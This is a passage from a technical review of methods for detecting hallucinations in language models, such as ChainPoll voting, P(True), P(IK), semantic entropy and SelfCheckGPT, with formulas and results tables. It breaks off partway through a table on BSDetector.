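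$$q(x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(\text{yes} \mid x, z)$$

Nobody can calculate this sum directly, because the number of possible texts is far too large. But each run of the judge is a random draw that comes out "yes" with probability $q$, so the share of "yes" verdicts is an unbiased estimate of $q$. Its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

If $q$ is 0.7, the standard deviation of the score is about 0.20 with five votes and 0.10 with 20, so two answers with the same $q$ can easily get scores of 0.6 and 0.8.

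The probability of the verdict token in a single run is a poor substitute for repeated judgements, because it gives $p(\text{yes} \mid x, z)$ for only one piece of reasoning. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of the verdicts that model judges choose, points out that when a judge reasons in text first, the verdict token usually just copies a decision already written down, so its probability reveals little about the alternatives. Finding out how often the judge would have reached a different verdict requires running the reasoning again.

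P(True), which involves no written reasoning, also has a sampled version for models that don't return probabilities. Agnimo and colleagues include it among their 46 estimators as "P(True) Empirical". They ask the model ten times whether its answer is true or false and use the share of replies that do not contain the word "True" as the uncertainty score:

$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{"True" appears in reply } n], \qquad N = 10$$

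This is close to ChainPoll without the chain of thought. A similarly named estimator in the same study, "P(True) Sampling", instead shows the model ten of its own answers before asking for a judgement, and then reads the token probability. Kadavath and colleagues similarly showed the model five of its own answers.

On the responses that Llama-2-13B wrote for RAGTruth, the sampled version had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.63 for P(True). It should have done slightly worse if it were only an approximation of the probability. The difference may come from how the two scores are calculated. In this study, P(True) is the probability that the next token is "True", without rescaling against "False". If a model tends to begin with "The proposed answer is", that probability would be low even when the reply goes on to call the answer true, while the sampled version finds the word anywhere in the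 reply. For the other two models in the study, neither version was informative on RAGTruth.

### When more votes help

A simple calculation shows how much voting could raise the AUROC. Suppose the judge says "yes" to each wrong answer with probability 0.7 and to each right answer with probability 0.3. With one vote, the wrong answer gets a "yes" and the right one a "no" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs, so the wrong answer scores higher. In another 42%, both get the same verdict, and these ties count as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70.

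With more votes, the scores of wrong and right answers overlap less:

| Independent votes per answer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.97 |

The improvement depends on the judge's votes on the same answer varying. Suppose instead that it always outputs "yes" for 70% of the wrong answers and always "no" for the other 30%, with the reverse for right answers. One vote still gives an AUROC of 0.70, and five or fifty votes give the same result because each repeats the first. In the formula, $q$ is 0 or 1 for every answer, so one vote is enough to determine it.

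Real judges probably fall between these cases. If the judge has a fixed verdict on a random half of the answers and votes independently on the rest, five votes give an AUROC of about 0.76. An operator can check where a judge falls by running it several times on a sample of answers and counting how often its verdicts on the same answer differ. If they almost never differ, extra votes cost money and barely change the score.

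If a judge model gives the same verdict every time, combining verdicts from different models can still help. In this example, three such judges would together reach an AUROC of 0.84 if their mistakes were independent. The benefit is smaller if they tend to miss the same errors.

Galileo defends voting with an argument borrowed from self-consistency, a technique in which a model solves a maths or logic problem several times and the most common answer wins. Valid arguments all lead to the right answer, while invalid ones can lead to different wrong answers, so the right answer should get the most votes. This works well for a maths problem, which has many possible wrong answers, but a yes-or-no question has only one. If the judge is prone to a particular mistake, most of its votes may agree on the wrong verdict, and more votes only make the score look more certain. In an extreme case, a judge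 that says "yes" (hallucinated) to 30% of wrong answers and 70% of right ones has an AUROC of 0.30 with one vote and 0.10 with five.

ChainPoll improves on self-consistency by keeping the share of votes instead of the majority verdict. In the example with independent votes, rounding the five votes to a majority verdict would lower the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.84.

### Six possible scores

Five votes can produce only six scores. For the judge that says "yes" to wrong answers with probability 0.7 and to right ones with probability 0.3, they are distributed as follows:

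| Score | Share of wrong answers | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 16.8% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 36.0% |
| 0.4 | 13.2% | 30.9% |
| 0.6 | 30.9% | 13.2% |
| 0.8 | 36.0% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 16.8% | 0.2% |

Flagging every score of 0.6 or more catches 84% of the wrong answers but also flags 16% of the right ones. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 catches 53% of the wrong answers and flags 3% of the right ones. There is no setting in between, whereas a continuous score would offer many.

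Ties also matter when the operator can review only a fixed number of answers. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong and there is time to check 100. About 52 answers score 1, so the operator checks all of those. The other 48 have to come from about 128 answers that score 0.8, and the operator can't use the score to choose among them. A judge that repeated the same verdict on an answer more consistently would produce even more ties, because most of its scores would be 0 or 1.

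Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, object to sampled verdicts. They call a single verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the judge's probability because it produces many ties and discards most of the information that could rank the answers. They rank answers by the rescaled probability of the verdict token instead. Five votes recover part of that information, but if the interface returns the probability, a single run gives a fine-grained score.

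### Averaging probabilities instead of counting verdicts

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how much information a judge's probabilities add. Their judges compared pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. In one set-up, the judge rated each response separately from 1 to 9. Each response's score was either the most likely rating or the average of all nine ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Across four judge models, two benchmarks and several ways of asking, the average was more accurate than the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons.

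Ties explain part of the difference. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 such pairs, the most likely ratings were tied in 17% of cases for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. On these tied pairs, the average rating had an accuracy of 72% for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, so the probabilities contained a preference that the most likely ratings did not show.

Wang and colleagues also found that written reasoning can make a judge less accurate. When GPT-4o explained itself before rating a response on RewardBench, the spread of its ratings (their standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1) shrank from 0.103 to 0.039. In most of the set-ups that used ratings, the average rating was more accurate without reasoning. Reasoning lowered Llama's accuracy from 79.3% to 72.7%, but GPT-4o's only from 88.0% to 87.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge loses its initial uncertainty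 when it commits to one line of reasoning.

The result from Wang and colleagues does not show that ChainPoll would do better without its chain of thought. They studied preferences between responses, not hallucinations, and generated only one piece of reasoning per judgement, always choosing the most likely next token. ChainPoll samples several pieces of reasoning, and if these reach different verdicts, the share of votes restores some of the lost uncertainty.

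Some judgements also depend on reasoning. When Wang and colleagues had the judge choose between two responses instead of rating each one, the smaller models often did much worse without reasoning. The accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model built for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, the other benchmark. Checking a subtraction in DROP may be similar, since the judge has to find the numbers and do the calculation before it can tell whether the answer is right.

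## Can a model state whether it knows the answer?

P(True) and ChainPoll both need a finished answer to judge. A model can also estimate, before it writes anything, whether it will answer a question correctly. An operator could then send hard questions elsewhere without first generating an answer.

### Predicting success from the question alone

Kadavath and colleagues trained their models to estimate P(IK), the share of a model's own answers to a question that are right. For each question, the team sampled 30 answers at temperature 1.0 and marked them. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know".

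The prediction comes from an added output head, a small component that turns the model's internal state at the last token of the question into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the head and the rest of the model together. For a question with $k$ right answers out of 30, the average loss at a prediction of $p$ is

$$L(p) = -\frac{k}{30}\log p - \frac{30-k}{30}\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $p = k/30$, so in the example training pushes the prediction towards 0.67.

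P(IK) gives every answer to a question the same score, so in the example the ten wrong answers and the twenty right ones would all get 0.67. It can identify questions on which the model is unreliable, but not which answers to a particular question are wrong. It can also overstate what the model knows when many answers are acceptable. For example, a model asked to name a composite number (one that is divisible by something other than one and itself) would be right about three-quarters of the time if it picked numbers from 1 to 100 at random.

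The team trained one version of the 52-billion-parameter classifier only on TriviaQA, and another on TriviaQA, Lambada, arithmetic and a set of Python programming tasks. Neither was trained on GSM8k. For the AUROC, a question counts as known if more than half of the model's 30 answers are right.

| P(IK) tested on | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
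|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The classifier trained only on TriviaQA ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. On Lambada it gave low scores to almost everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. Training on Lambada fixed this, but an operator can't train on every task users might ask about. GSM8k is the best test of how the classifier does on tasks it wasn't trained on. More varied training raised its AUROC there from 0.624 to 0.752, but also changed it from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

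P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although the training questions included no source material. P(IK) was 18% when the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and it rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. On GSM8k, correct hints raised P(IK), incorrect hints raised it less, and irrelevant hints lowered it.

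### Self-knowledge or difficulty?

A classifier could do well on these tests by learning which questions are hard for language models in general, rather than which ones its own model can answer. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different pretraining data. Model A had seen a high-quality dataset four times, while Model B had seen it once, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The TriviaQA test set had 650 questions that only A got right and 826 that only B got right.

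| Average P(IK) | Only A right | Only B right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) scores to the questions that it could answer. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have given higher scores to the same group of questions. But the differences are only six or seven percentage points, and a model with good self-knowledge would separate the groups much more widely.

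The team also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted its own successes better than model A predicted them, with AUROCs of 0.872 and 0.846. Both models reached 0.863 on A's successes, so A had no advantage in predicting its own.

### Confidence in words and numbers

Training an output head requires access to the model's weights, but anyone can ask a model to write down its confidence. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training a model to write its confidence as a percentage, but dropped the idea when early experiments showed no major gains.

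Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, prompted post-trained models for their confidence, without further training. In their basic prompt, they asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct. In another, they asked for several guesses with a probability for each, and kept the guess with the highest probability. In a third, they asked the model to choose a phrase such as "almost certain", which they converted into a number using a survey of 123 people.

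The table gives expected calibration errors for gpt-3.5-turbo. SciQ is a set of science exam questions.

| Calibration error | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples giving the most common answer | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), estimated by sampling | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
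| A phrase, converted by the survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |

Asking for four guesses helped most on SciQ and TruthfulQA. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where experiments had found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Asking the model to write out its reasoning before answering did not improve calibration. The results for Llama-2-70B-Chat were less consistent than those for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

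Better calibration did not improve ranking much. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, not by AUROC. On SciQ, this area was 0.744 with one guess, 0.763 with four, and 0.752 for agreement among samples.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found one reason why ranking is difficult. Their models' stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and on GSM8k the answers were right much less often than that. With so few values, many right and wrong answers tie. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence for 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and 90% for the rest. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, the right answer has the higher confidence in 32% of pairs and the two tie in 56%. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is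 0.60.

Xiong and colleagues tried several remedies. In one, they asked for the confidence in a new chat, as if someone else had written the answer. In another, they had the model split the problem into steps, give a confidence for each and multiply them together, so five steps at 95% would give 77%. Suitable prompts greatly reduced calibration error, but telling right answers from wrong ones remained hard, especially in subjects that need professional knowledge.

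Wang and Zhang describe a newer prompt that adds "none of the above" to the list of guesses and requires the probabilities to sum to one. This lets a model assign most of the probability to all its guesses being wrong. But Wang and Zhang warn that a model's stated confidence may reflect a learned communication style rather than what it knows.

The word "confidence" may be part of the problem. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate each of their answers from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, the effort the task took and the model's ability to do it. The tests covered 38 tasks in eight domains, from coding to understanding people.

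For most models, effort or ability predicted errors better than confidence. The best of the seven ratings outperformed confidence by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points of AUROC, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Choosing the best rating after seeing the results exaggerates the gain, although effort was most often the best rating. Effort was most useful on tasks that require reasoning. On tasks that mainly required recalling facts, confidence and ability were usually better, so the advantage of effort may not extend to factual hallucinations.

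Bhattacharyya and colleagues also had models assess themselves before answering hard questions, and allowed them to decline. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right 28% of the time when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 32% with no instruction to assess itself, 35% if the prompt told it to consider its confidence first, and 39% if the prompt mentioned effort instead. Gemini 3.0 Flash improved only from 52.4% to 53.2% at best. Gemini's self-ratings helped predict which answers would be wrong, but it rarely declined. An operator could get better results from such a model by setting a cut-off on the ratings than by letting the model decide when to decline.

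### Questions that nobody can answer

Another way to test self-knowledge is to ask questions that have no known answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected 1,032 such questions from websites such as Quora, keeping only those that three annotators all considered unanswerable. Examples include whether we are alone in the universe and what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. They added 2,337 similar questions answerable from Wikipedia and called the dataset SelfAware.

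The software looks for expressions of uncertainty by comparing each response with a list of reference sentences. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall in spotting unanswerable questions. GPT-4 scored 75% and two human volunteers averaged 85%. A model that expressed uncertainty about every question in the full dataset would score 47%. Larger models and post-trained models generally did better. The gap between GPT-4 and the volunteers is uncertain because both results come from samples of only 100 questions. Such a sample would contain about 31 unanswerable questions if it had the same mix as the full dataset, so a few different responses could close much of the gap.

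SelfAware also doesn't measure whether a model knows the limits of its own knowledge. A model can learn to reply cautiously to questions about the distant future or the meaning of life, but this doesn't help with a question like when Adam Kalai's birthday is, which has an answer the model doesn't know. The scoring also penalises a model for expressing uncertainty about answerable questions. GPT-4 got only 43% of those right, so it would often have had good reason to be uncertain.

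*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) looks instead at questions that a particular model can't answer. It argues that training a model to produce a confidence score, as in P(IK), does not teach it to refuse. Its method trains the model on an "Idk" dataset, in which "I don't know" is the standard refusal.

### Does trained self-knowledge carry over to new tasks?

The P(IK) results left unclear how well a model could apply what it had learned to unfamiliar tasks. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) studied this question in six Llama-2 and Mistral models in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They trained each model to predict whether a given answer was correct, so their method is closer to a trained version of P(True) than to P(IK).

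Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat methods without such training, though results kept improving up to about 5,000. The training data contained almost no social science, yet the models judged answers in those subjects about as well as in others. Training on multiple-choice questions also helped with open questions, and vice versa. On SelfAware, the trained models gave unanswerable questions lower confidence than a true-or-false prompt did without training.

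However, Kapoor and colleagues found little sign that the models were using knowledge about themselves. Mistral 7B predicted errors in Llama-2 7B's answers better than Llama-2 7B did. In another test, the researchers kept the correctness labels but replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones, so that a model could learn only which questions tend to cause errors. This worked surprisingly well, though clearly worse than training on the original answers. The models had therefore learned partly to recognise hard questions and partly to judge whether an answer fits its question.

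*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions made before answering. The models choose whether to attempt a problem or delegate it to a stronger system. The team sampled five answers to each problem to label whether it was solvable. A maths problem counts as solvable if at least one answer is right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three are, because a guess is more likely to be right on multiple choice.

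Training a model to assess its own ability can change that ability. When Yang and colleagues trained models to output only the correct decision, the models kept on average 34% of their original performance in maths and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct decisions and penalised wrong ones, left performance almost unchanged. The team therefore retested every model after training and compared its decisions with what it could now solve.

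The table shows how well reinforcement learning worked on the training subject and on other subjects. The score, macro F1, averages the F1 for the two decisions, so a model that attempts every question scores poorly.

| Macro F1 | Before training | Trained on maths | Trained on science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, coding | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
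| Qwen3-4B, maths | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B, coding | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Every model improved on subjects outside its training, even on coding, where the untrained models had attempted every problem. Transfer was weakest when Qwen3-4B was trained on maths and tested on science. In maths, it scored 0.80 without writing any answers, slightly above the 0.78 from checking whether five sampled answers agreed.

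Some of this success comes from recognising the type of problem. The maths test combined GSM8k with two harder collections, so a model could do fairly well by attempting most GSM8k problems and delegating most of the others. When Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions within each collection, the scores fell by only 3 to 10 percentage points.

To check whether the Qwen models' decisions reflected only general difficulty, the study compared them with a separate model, OLMoE. Each model attempted 722 coding problems 32 times each. The Qwen models' decisions correlated with their own success rates at 0.22 to 0.32 after adjusting for OLMoE's, but with OLMoE's at only 0.04 to 0.09 after adjusting for their own. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than the small differences found in 2022. But OLMoE is a single model from another family, so the Qwen models may have learned what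 is hard for models like themselves rather than for each one in particular.

A good estimate of difficulty may be enough for deciding where to send a question. When Qwen3-1.7B delegated the maths problems it selected to a much larger model, overall accuracy rose from 60% to 73%. Delegating the same number at random gave 65%, and sending everything to the larger model gave 86%.

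## What can be read from token probabilities and repeated answers?

Uncertainty measures, whether they use token probabilities or repeated answers, assume that a model without the relevant knowledge spreads its probability over many possibilities. In *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), Manakul, Liusie and Gales illustrate this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability, because Messi appears often in its training data. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the one the model writes may well be false.

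### Scores from a single answer

The simplest score is the probability of the whole answer, which software usually calculates as a sum of logarithms:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

To offset the penalty on long answers, length normalisation divides this sum by the number of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The exponential of the average token log probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and perplexity is the reciprocal of that mean. A detector can instead use only the probability of the least likely token, since one wrong name or date can make a sentence false.

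Suppose a model writes a date with a probability of 0.1 and every other token with a probability of 0.95. The scores depend on how long the sentence around the date is:

| | Four-token answer | Ten-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.086 | 0.063 |
| Geometric mean | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Least likely token | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The date is equally doubtful in both answers, but the whole-answer probability makes the longer one look less certain, while the geometric mean makes it look much more certain because the easy words outweigh the date. Using only the least likely token's probability avoids this problem here, but a longer answer has more places where an unusual word choice could produce a low probability. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that length normalisation has had some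 success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

Token entropy takes into account all the tokens that could have come next, not just the one that the model wrote. At position $t$, with $p_t(v)$ as the probability of token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$, it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)\,\ln p_t(v)$$

Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if three tokens share it equally. A score for the whole answer can use the average or maximum entropy of its tokens.

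Entropy is also sensitive to wording. It is 1.10 nats whether the model is choosing among three equally likely ways to begin a correct sentence or three equally likely birthdays, but only the birthdays indicate that the model lacks a fact. Some of the 46 estimators that Agnimo and colleagues tested are designed to correct for this. TokenSAR gives more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning, and Claim-Conditioned Probability takes into account whether the alternative tokens would change the claim.

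### SelfCheckGPT

A different way to find unsupported claims is to ask the same question again and see which claims recur. SelfCheckGPT does this for each sentence of a response, using about 20 new responses that the model samples at temperature 1.0. It is a black-box method. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways to compare a sentence with the samples:

- BERTScore measures how similar the sentence is to the closest sentence in each sample.
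- The question-answering version generates multiple-choice questions from the response and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers.
- The n-gram version counts how often words or short phrases occur in the samples. Its best variant scores a sentence by its rarest word.
- The NLI version uses a natural language inference model, which is trained to decide whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the average probability of a contradiction.
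- The prompt version asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence.

In the prompt version, sample $n$ gets $x_i^n = 0$ if it supports sentence $i$, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the reply is unclear. The score is the average over $N$ samples:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

If 14 of 20 samples fail to support a sentence, its score is 0.7. This version does ask for a judgement, but only on whether two texts agree, not on whether the answer is true.

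Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences in them. About 73% of the sentences contained an inaccuracy, which sets the chance levels in the table.

| AUPRC | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.730 | 0.270 |
| GPT-3, average log-probability | 0.832 | 0.540 |
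| GPT-3, least likely token | 0.875 | 0.505 |
| LLaMA-30B, average log-probability | 0.754 | 0.413 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.820 | 0.442 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 0.843 | 0.481 |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 0.856 | 0.585 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 0.925 | 0.661 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 0.934 | 0.671 |

The NLI and prompt versions of SelfCheckGPT clearly beat GPT-3's own token probabilities. The BERTScore version did not, so how the answers are compared matters as much as the sampling. Friel and Sanyal compared ChainPoll only with the BERTScore and n-gram versions, so its lead might have been smaller against the stronger NLI and prompt versions.

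When a model's token probabilities are unavailable, another model can score its text instead. LLaMA, used this way on GPT-3's text, did little better than chance at finding inaccurate sentences. Manakul and colleagues suggest that models differ in style, so LLaMA can assign a low probability to a word that is ordinary for GPT-3.

The prompt version requires a lot of computation. The passages had eight sentences on average, so 20 samples mean about 160 judgements per passage. Using four samples reduces this to about 32, and the correlation with human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. The NLI model performed nearly as well as the prompt version and is much smaller than a language model like GPT-3.

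Long responses cause another difficulty, because two accurate biographies may mention different facts. In the prompt version, a sample that omits a fact counts against a sentence stating it, even if the sentence is true. The NLI version ignores the "neither" category and compares only entailment with contradiction, so omissions should affect the score less.

### Semantic entropy

To calculate semantic entropy, the software samples several answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other as answers to "What is the capital of France?", but without the question, "Paris" would not entail the full sentence. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment in their main experiments.

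The probability of a group $c$ is the total probability of the answers in it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of these totals:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

Nobody can list every possible answer, so the software uses the sampled ones and rescales the group probabilities to sum to one. For models that don't return token probabilities, the discrete version uses each group's share of the samples instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performs about as well.

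Suppose that ten sampled answers fall into groups of seven, two and one. The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

If ten sampled answers have the same meaning but different wordings, entropy computed over the wordings is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats, the maximum for ten samples. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, which removes the differences due only to wording. It is therefore 0 for these ten answers, whether they are right or wrong.

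Like P(IK), semantic entropy gives every answer to a question the same score. In the example, the answer that appeared seven times and the one that appeared once both get 0.80. Measuring how many other samples agree with each answer would distinguish them, because six of the other nine agree with the common answer and none agrees with the rare one.

Grouping can also make a model appear uncertain about a fact on which its answers agree. When Llama 2 answered a question about the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, some samples gave the date as 1 October 1998 and others only as 1998. The entailment check put these in separate groups because a year does not entail a day.

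### The comparison with P(True) in 2024

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect one type of hallucination, confabulation, which they define as a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, in that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random sampling seed. For instance, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. This definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained them, falsehoods that it produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

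Their main test used six post-trained models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. These answered 400 questions from each of five datasets:

- TriviaQA
- SQuAD, general-knowledge questions based on Wikipedia
- BioASQ, questions about the life sciences
- NQ-Open, questions that people had typed into Google Search
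- SVAMP, elementary maths problems

The researchers left out the source passages that come with some of these datasets because the models made too few mistakes when they could read them. For each question, they calculated the entropy from ten answers that a model produced at temperature 1. The model also produced one answer at temperature 0.1, which GPT-4 marked by comparing it with the reference answer.

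The P(True) prompt used here contained more information than the simplest version does. It listed all the model's sampled answers, followed by the most probable one, and the model judged whether that last answer was true. The prompt also included up to 20 examples from the same dataset with the correct judgements, whereas semantic entropy used no labelled examples.

| | Average AUROC over 30 combinations of model and dataset |
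|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with samples and solved examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy beat P(True) by 0.092 and entropy without grouping by 0.099. The ungrouped score was already length-normalised, so most of semantic entropy's advantage over ordinary entropy comes from taking account of meaning. Its average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve with size, and Farquhar and colleagues expected it might become more competitive for very capable models. The result is therefore strong evidence about open models from 2023 but weaker evidence about later and larger ones.

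Semantic entropy is not meant to catch errors that a model repeats in every sample, because they leave no variation to measure. The AUROC counts these errors along with all other wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that semantic entropy detects confabulations at least as well as the AUROC figures indicate, and that confabulations made up a large part of the models' errors.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested longer text, using biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people with little coverage online. Resampled biographies would differ mostly in which facts they mention. The researchers therefore split each biography into separate claims and, for each claim, had a model write six questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times. Each claim's score was the semantic entropy of the answers, including the original claim, averaged over its questions.

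GPT-4 did not return token probabilities at the time, so the researchers used discrete semantic entropy and estimated P(True) from ten sampled yes-or-no replies. Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC, but when they discarded the 20% of claims with the worst scores, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True). Only 45 of the 150 claims were false, so small differences in this test are weak evidence that one method is better.

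### One answer instead of ten

Sampling ten answers multiplies the cost of generation, and grouping them adds further work for another model. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, argue that the token entropies of a single answer contain enough information to avoid this. Earlier scores usually reduced them to an average. The Calibrated Entropy Score combines the average $\bar{h}$ with the maximum $h_{\max}$:

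$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{\hat{F}_0(\bar{h}) \cdot \hat{F}_0(h_{\max})}$$

Here $\hat{F}_0(z)$ is the share of token entropies at or below $z$ in a collection of answers without hallucinations. If a new answer's average token entropy is higher than 80% of the entropies in this collection, and its maximum is higher than 95% of them, the score is $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.95} \approx 0.87$. Someone has to label answers to build the collection, though unlabelled answers will do if hallucinations are rare among them.

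Villani and colleagues at the bank JPMorganChase tested ten models on eight question-answering datasets. They report that the score beat other methods that use one answer and was statistically indistinguishable in performance from methods that sample several. If others confirm this, repeated sampling will be harder to justify for models that return token probabilities.

The score may work less well on long answers. Villani and colleagues assume in their theory that the token entropies of a correct answer are independent draws from the same distribution. $\hat{F}_0(h_{\max})$ then averages about 0.91 for a correct answer of ten tokens and 0.99 for one of 100 tokens. The maximum is therefore close to the top of the scale even for a correct answer if it is long, and only the average can still separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

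Other detectors use the model's internal states, the numbers it computes before producing token probabilities. Many of these white-box methods need labelled training data. One of them, the trained classifier in Farquhar and colleagues' comparison, did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why internal states could still be useful. In its example, a small Qwen model's sampled answers to a maths question agree on a wrong result, but the model's internal state resembles those associated with uncertainty.

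### Combining agreement with a verdict

When internal states are unavailable, asking the model to judge an answer may catch errors on which the samples agree. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023) introduces BSDetector, which combines this judgement with the agreement between samples. Chen and Mueller note that a model might repeat the same nonsensical answer every time, yet label it wrong when asked to check it.

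The first part, observed consistency, compares the original answer $y$ with $k = 5$ new ones. The prompt for the new answers asks for a step-by-step explanation, which makes them more varied. For each new answer $y_i$, an NLI model estimates the probability that it does not contradict the original, $s_i$. This estimate can be unreliable for one-word answers, so the formula also includes an exact match:

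$$O = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(0.8\,s_i + 0.2\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = y]\bigr)$$

The second part, self-reflection certainty $S$, comes from asking the model whether the answer is correct, incorrect or uncertain, and then asking whether it is really sure. Each reply follows a written explanation and counts as 1, 0 or 0.5. Chen and Mueller chose these options because numerical ratings from 0 to 100 nearly always came out above 90. The final confidence is

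$$C = \beta O + (1-\beta) S, \qquad \beta = 0.7$$

A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to agreement, although the paper describes it as reflecting trust in the model's verdict. With $\beta = 0.7$, an answer that all five samples repeat scores at least 0.70, even if the model rejects it both times. An answer with a consistency of 0.60 scores 0.72 if the model accepts it both times. The verdict can lower a repeated error's score, but not enough to distinguish it from many ordinary answers.

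The table shows AUROCs for GPT-3.5 Turbo. CSQA is a set of multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

| | Agreement alone | Verdict alone | BSDetector without step-by-step samples | BSDetector |
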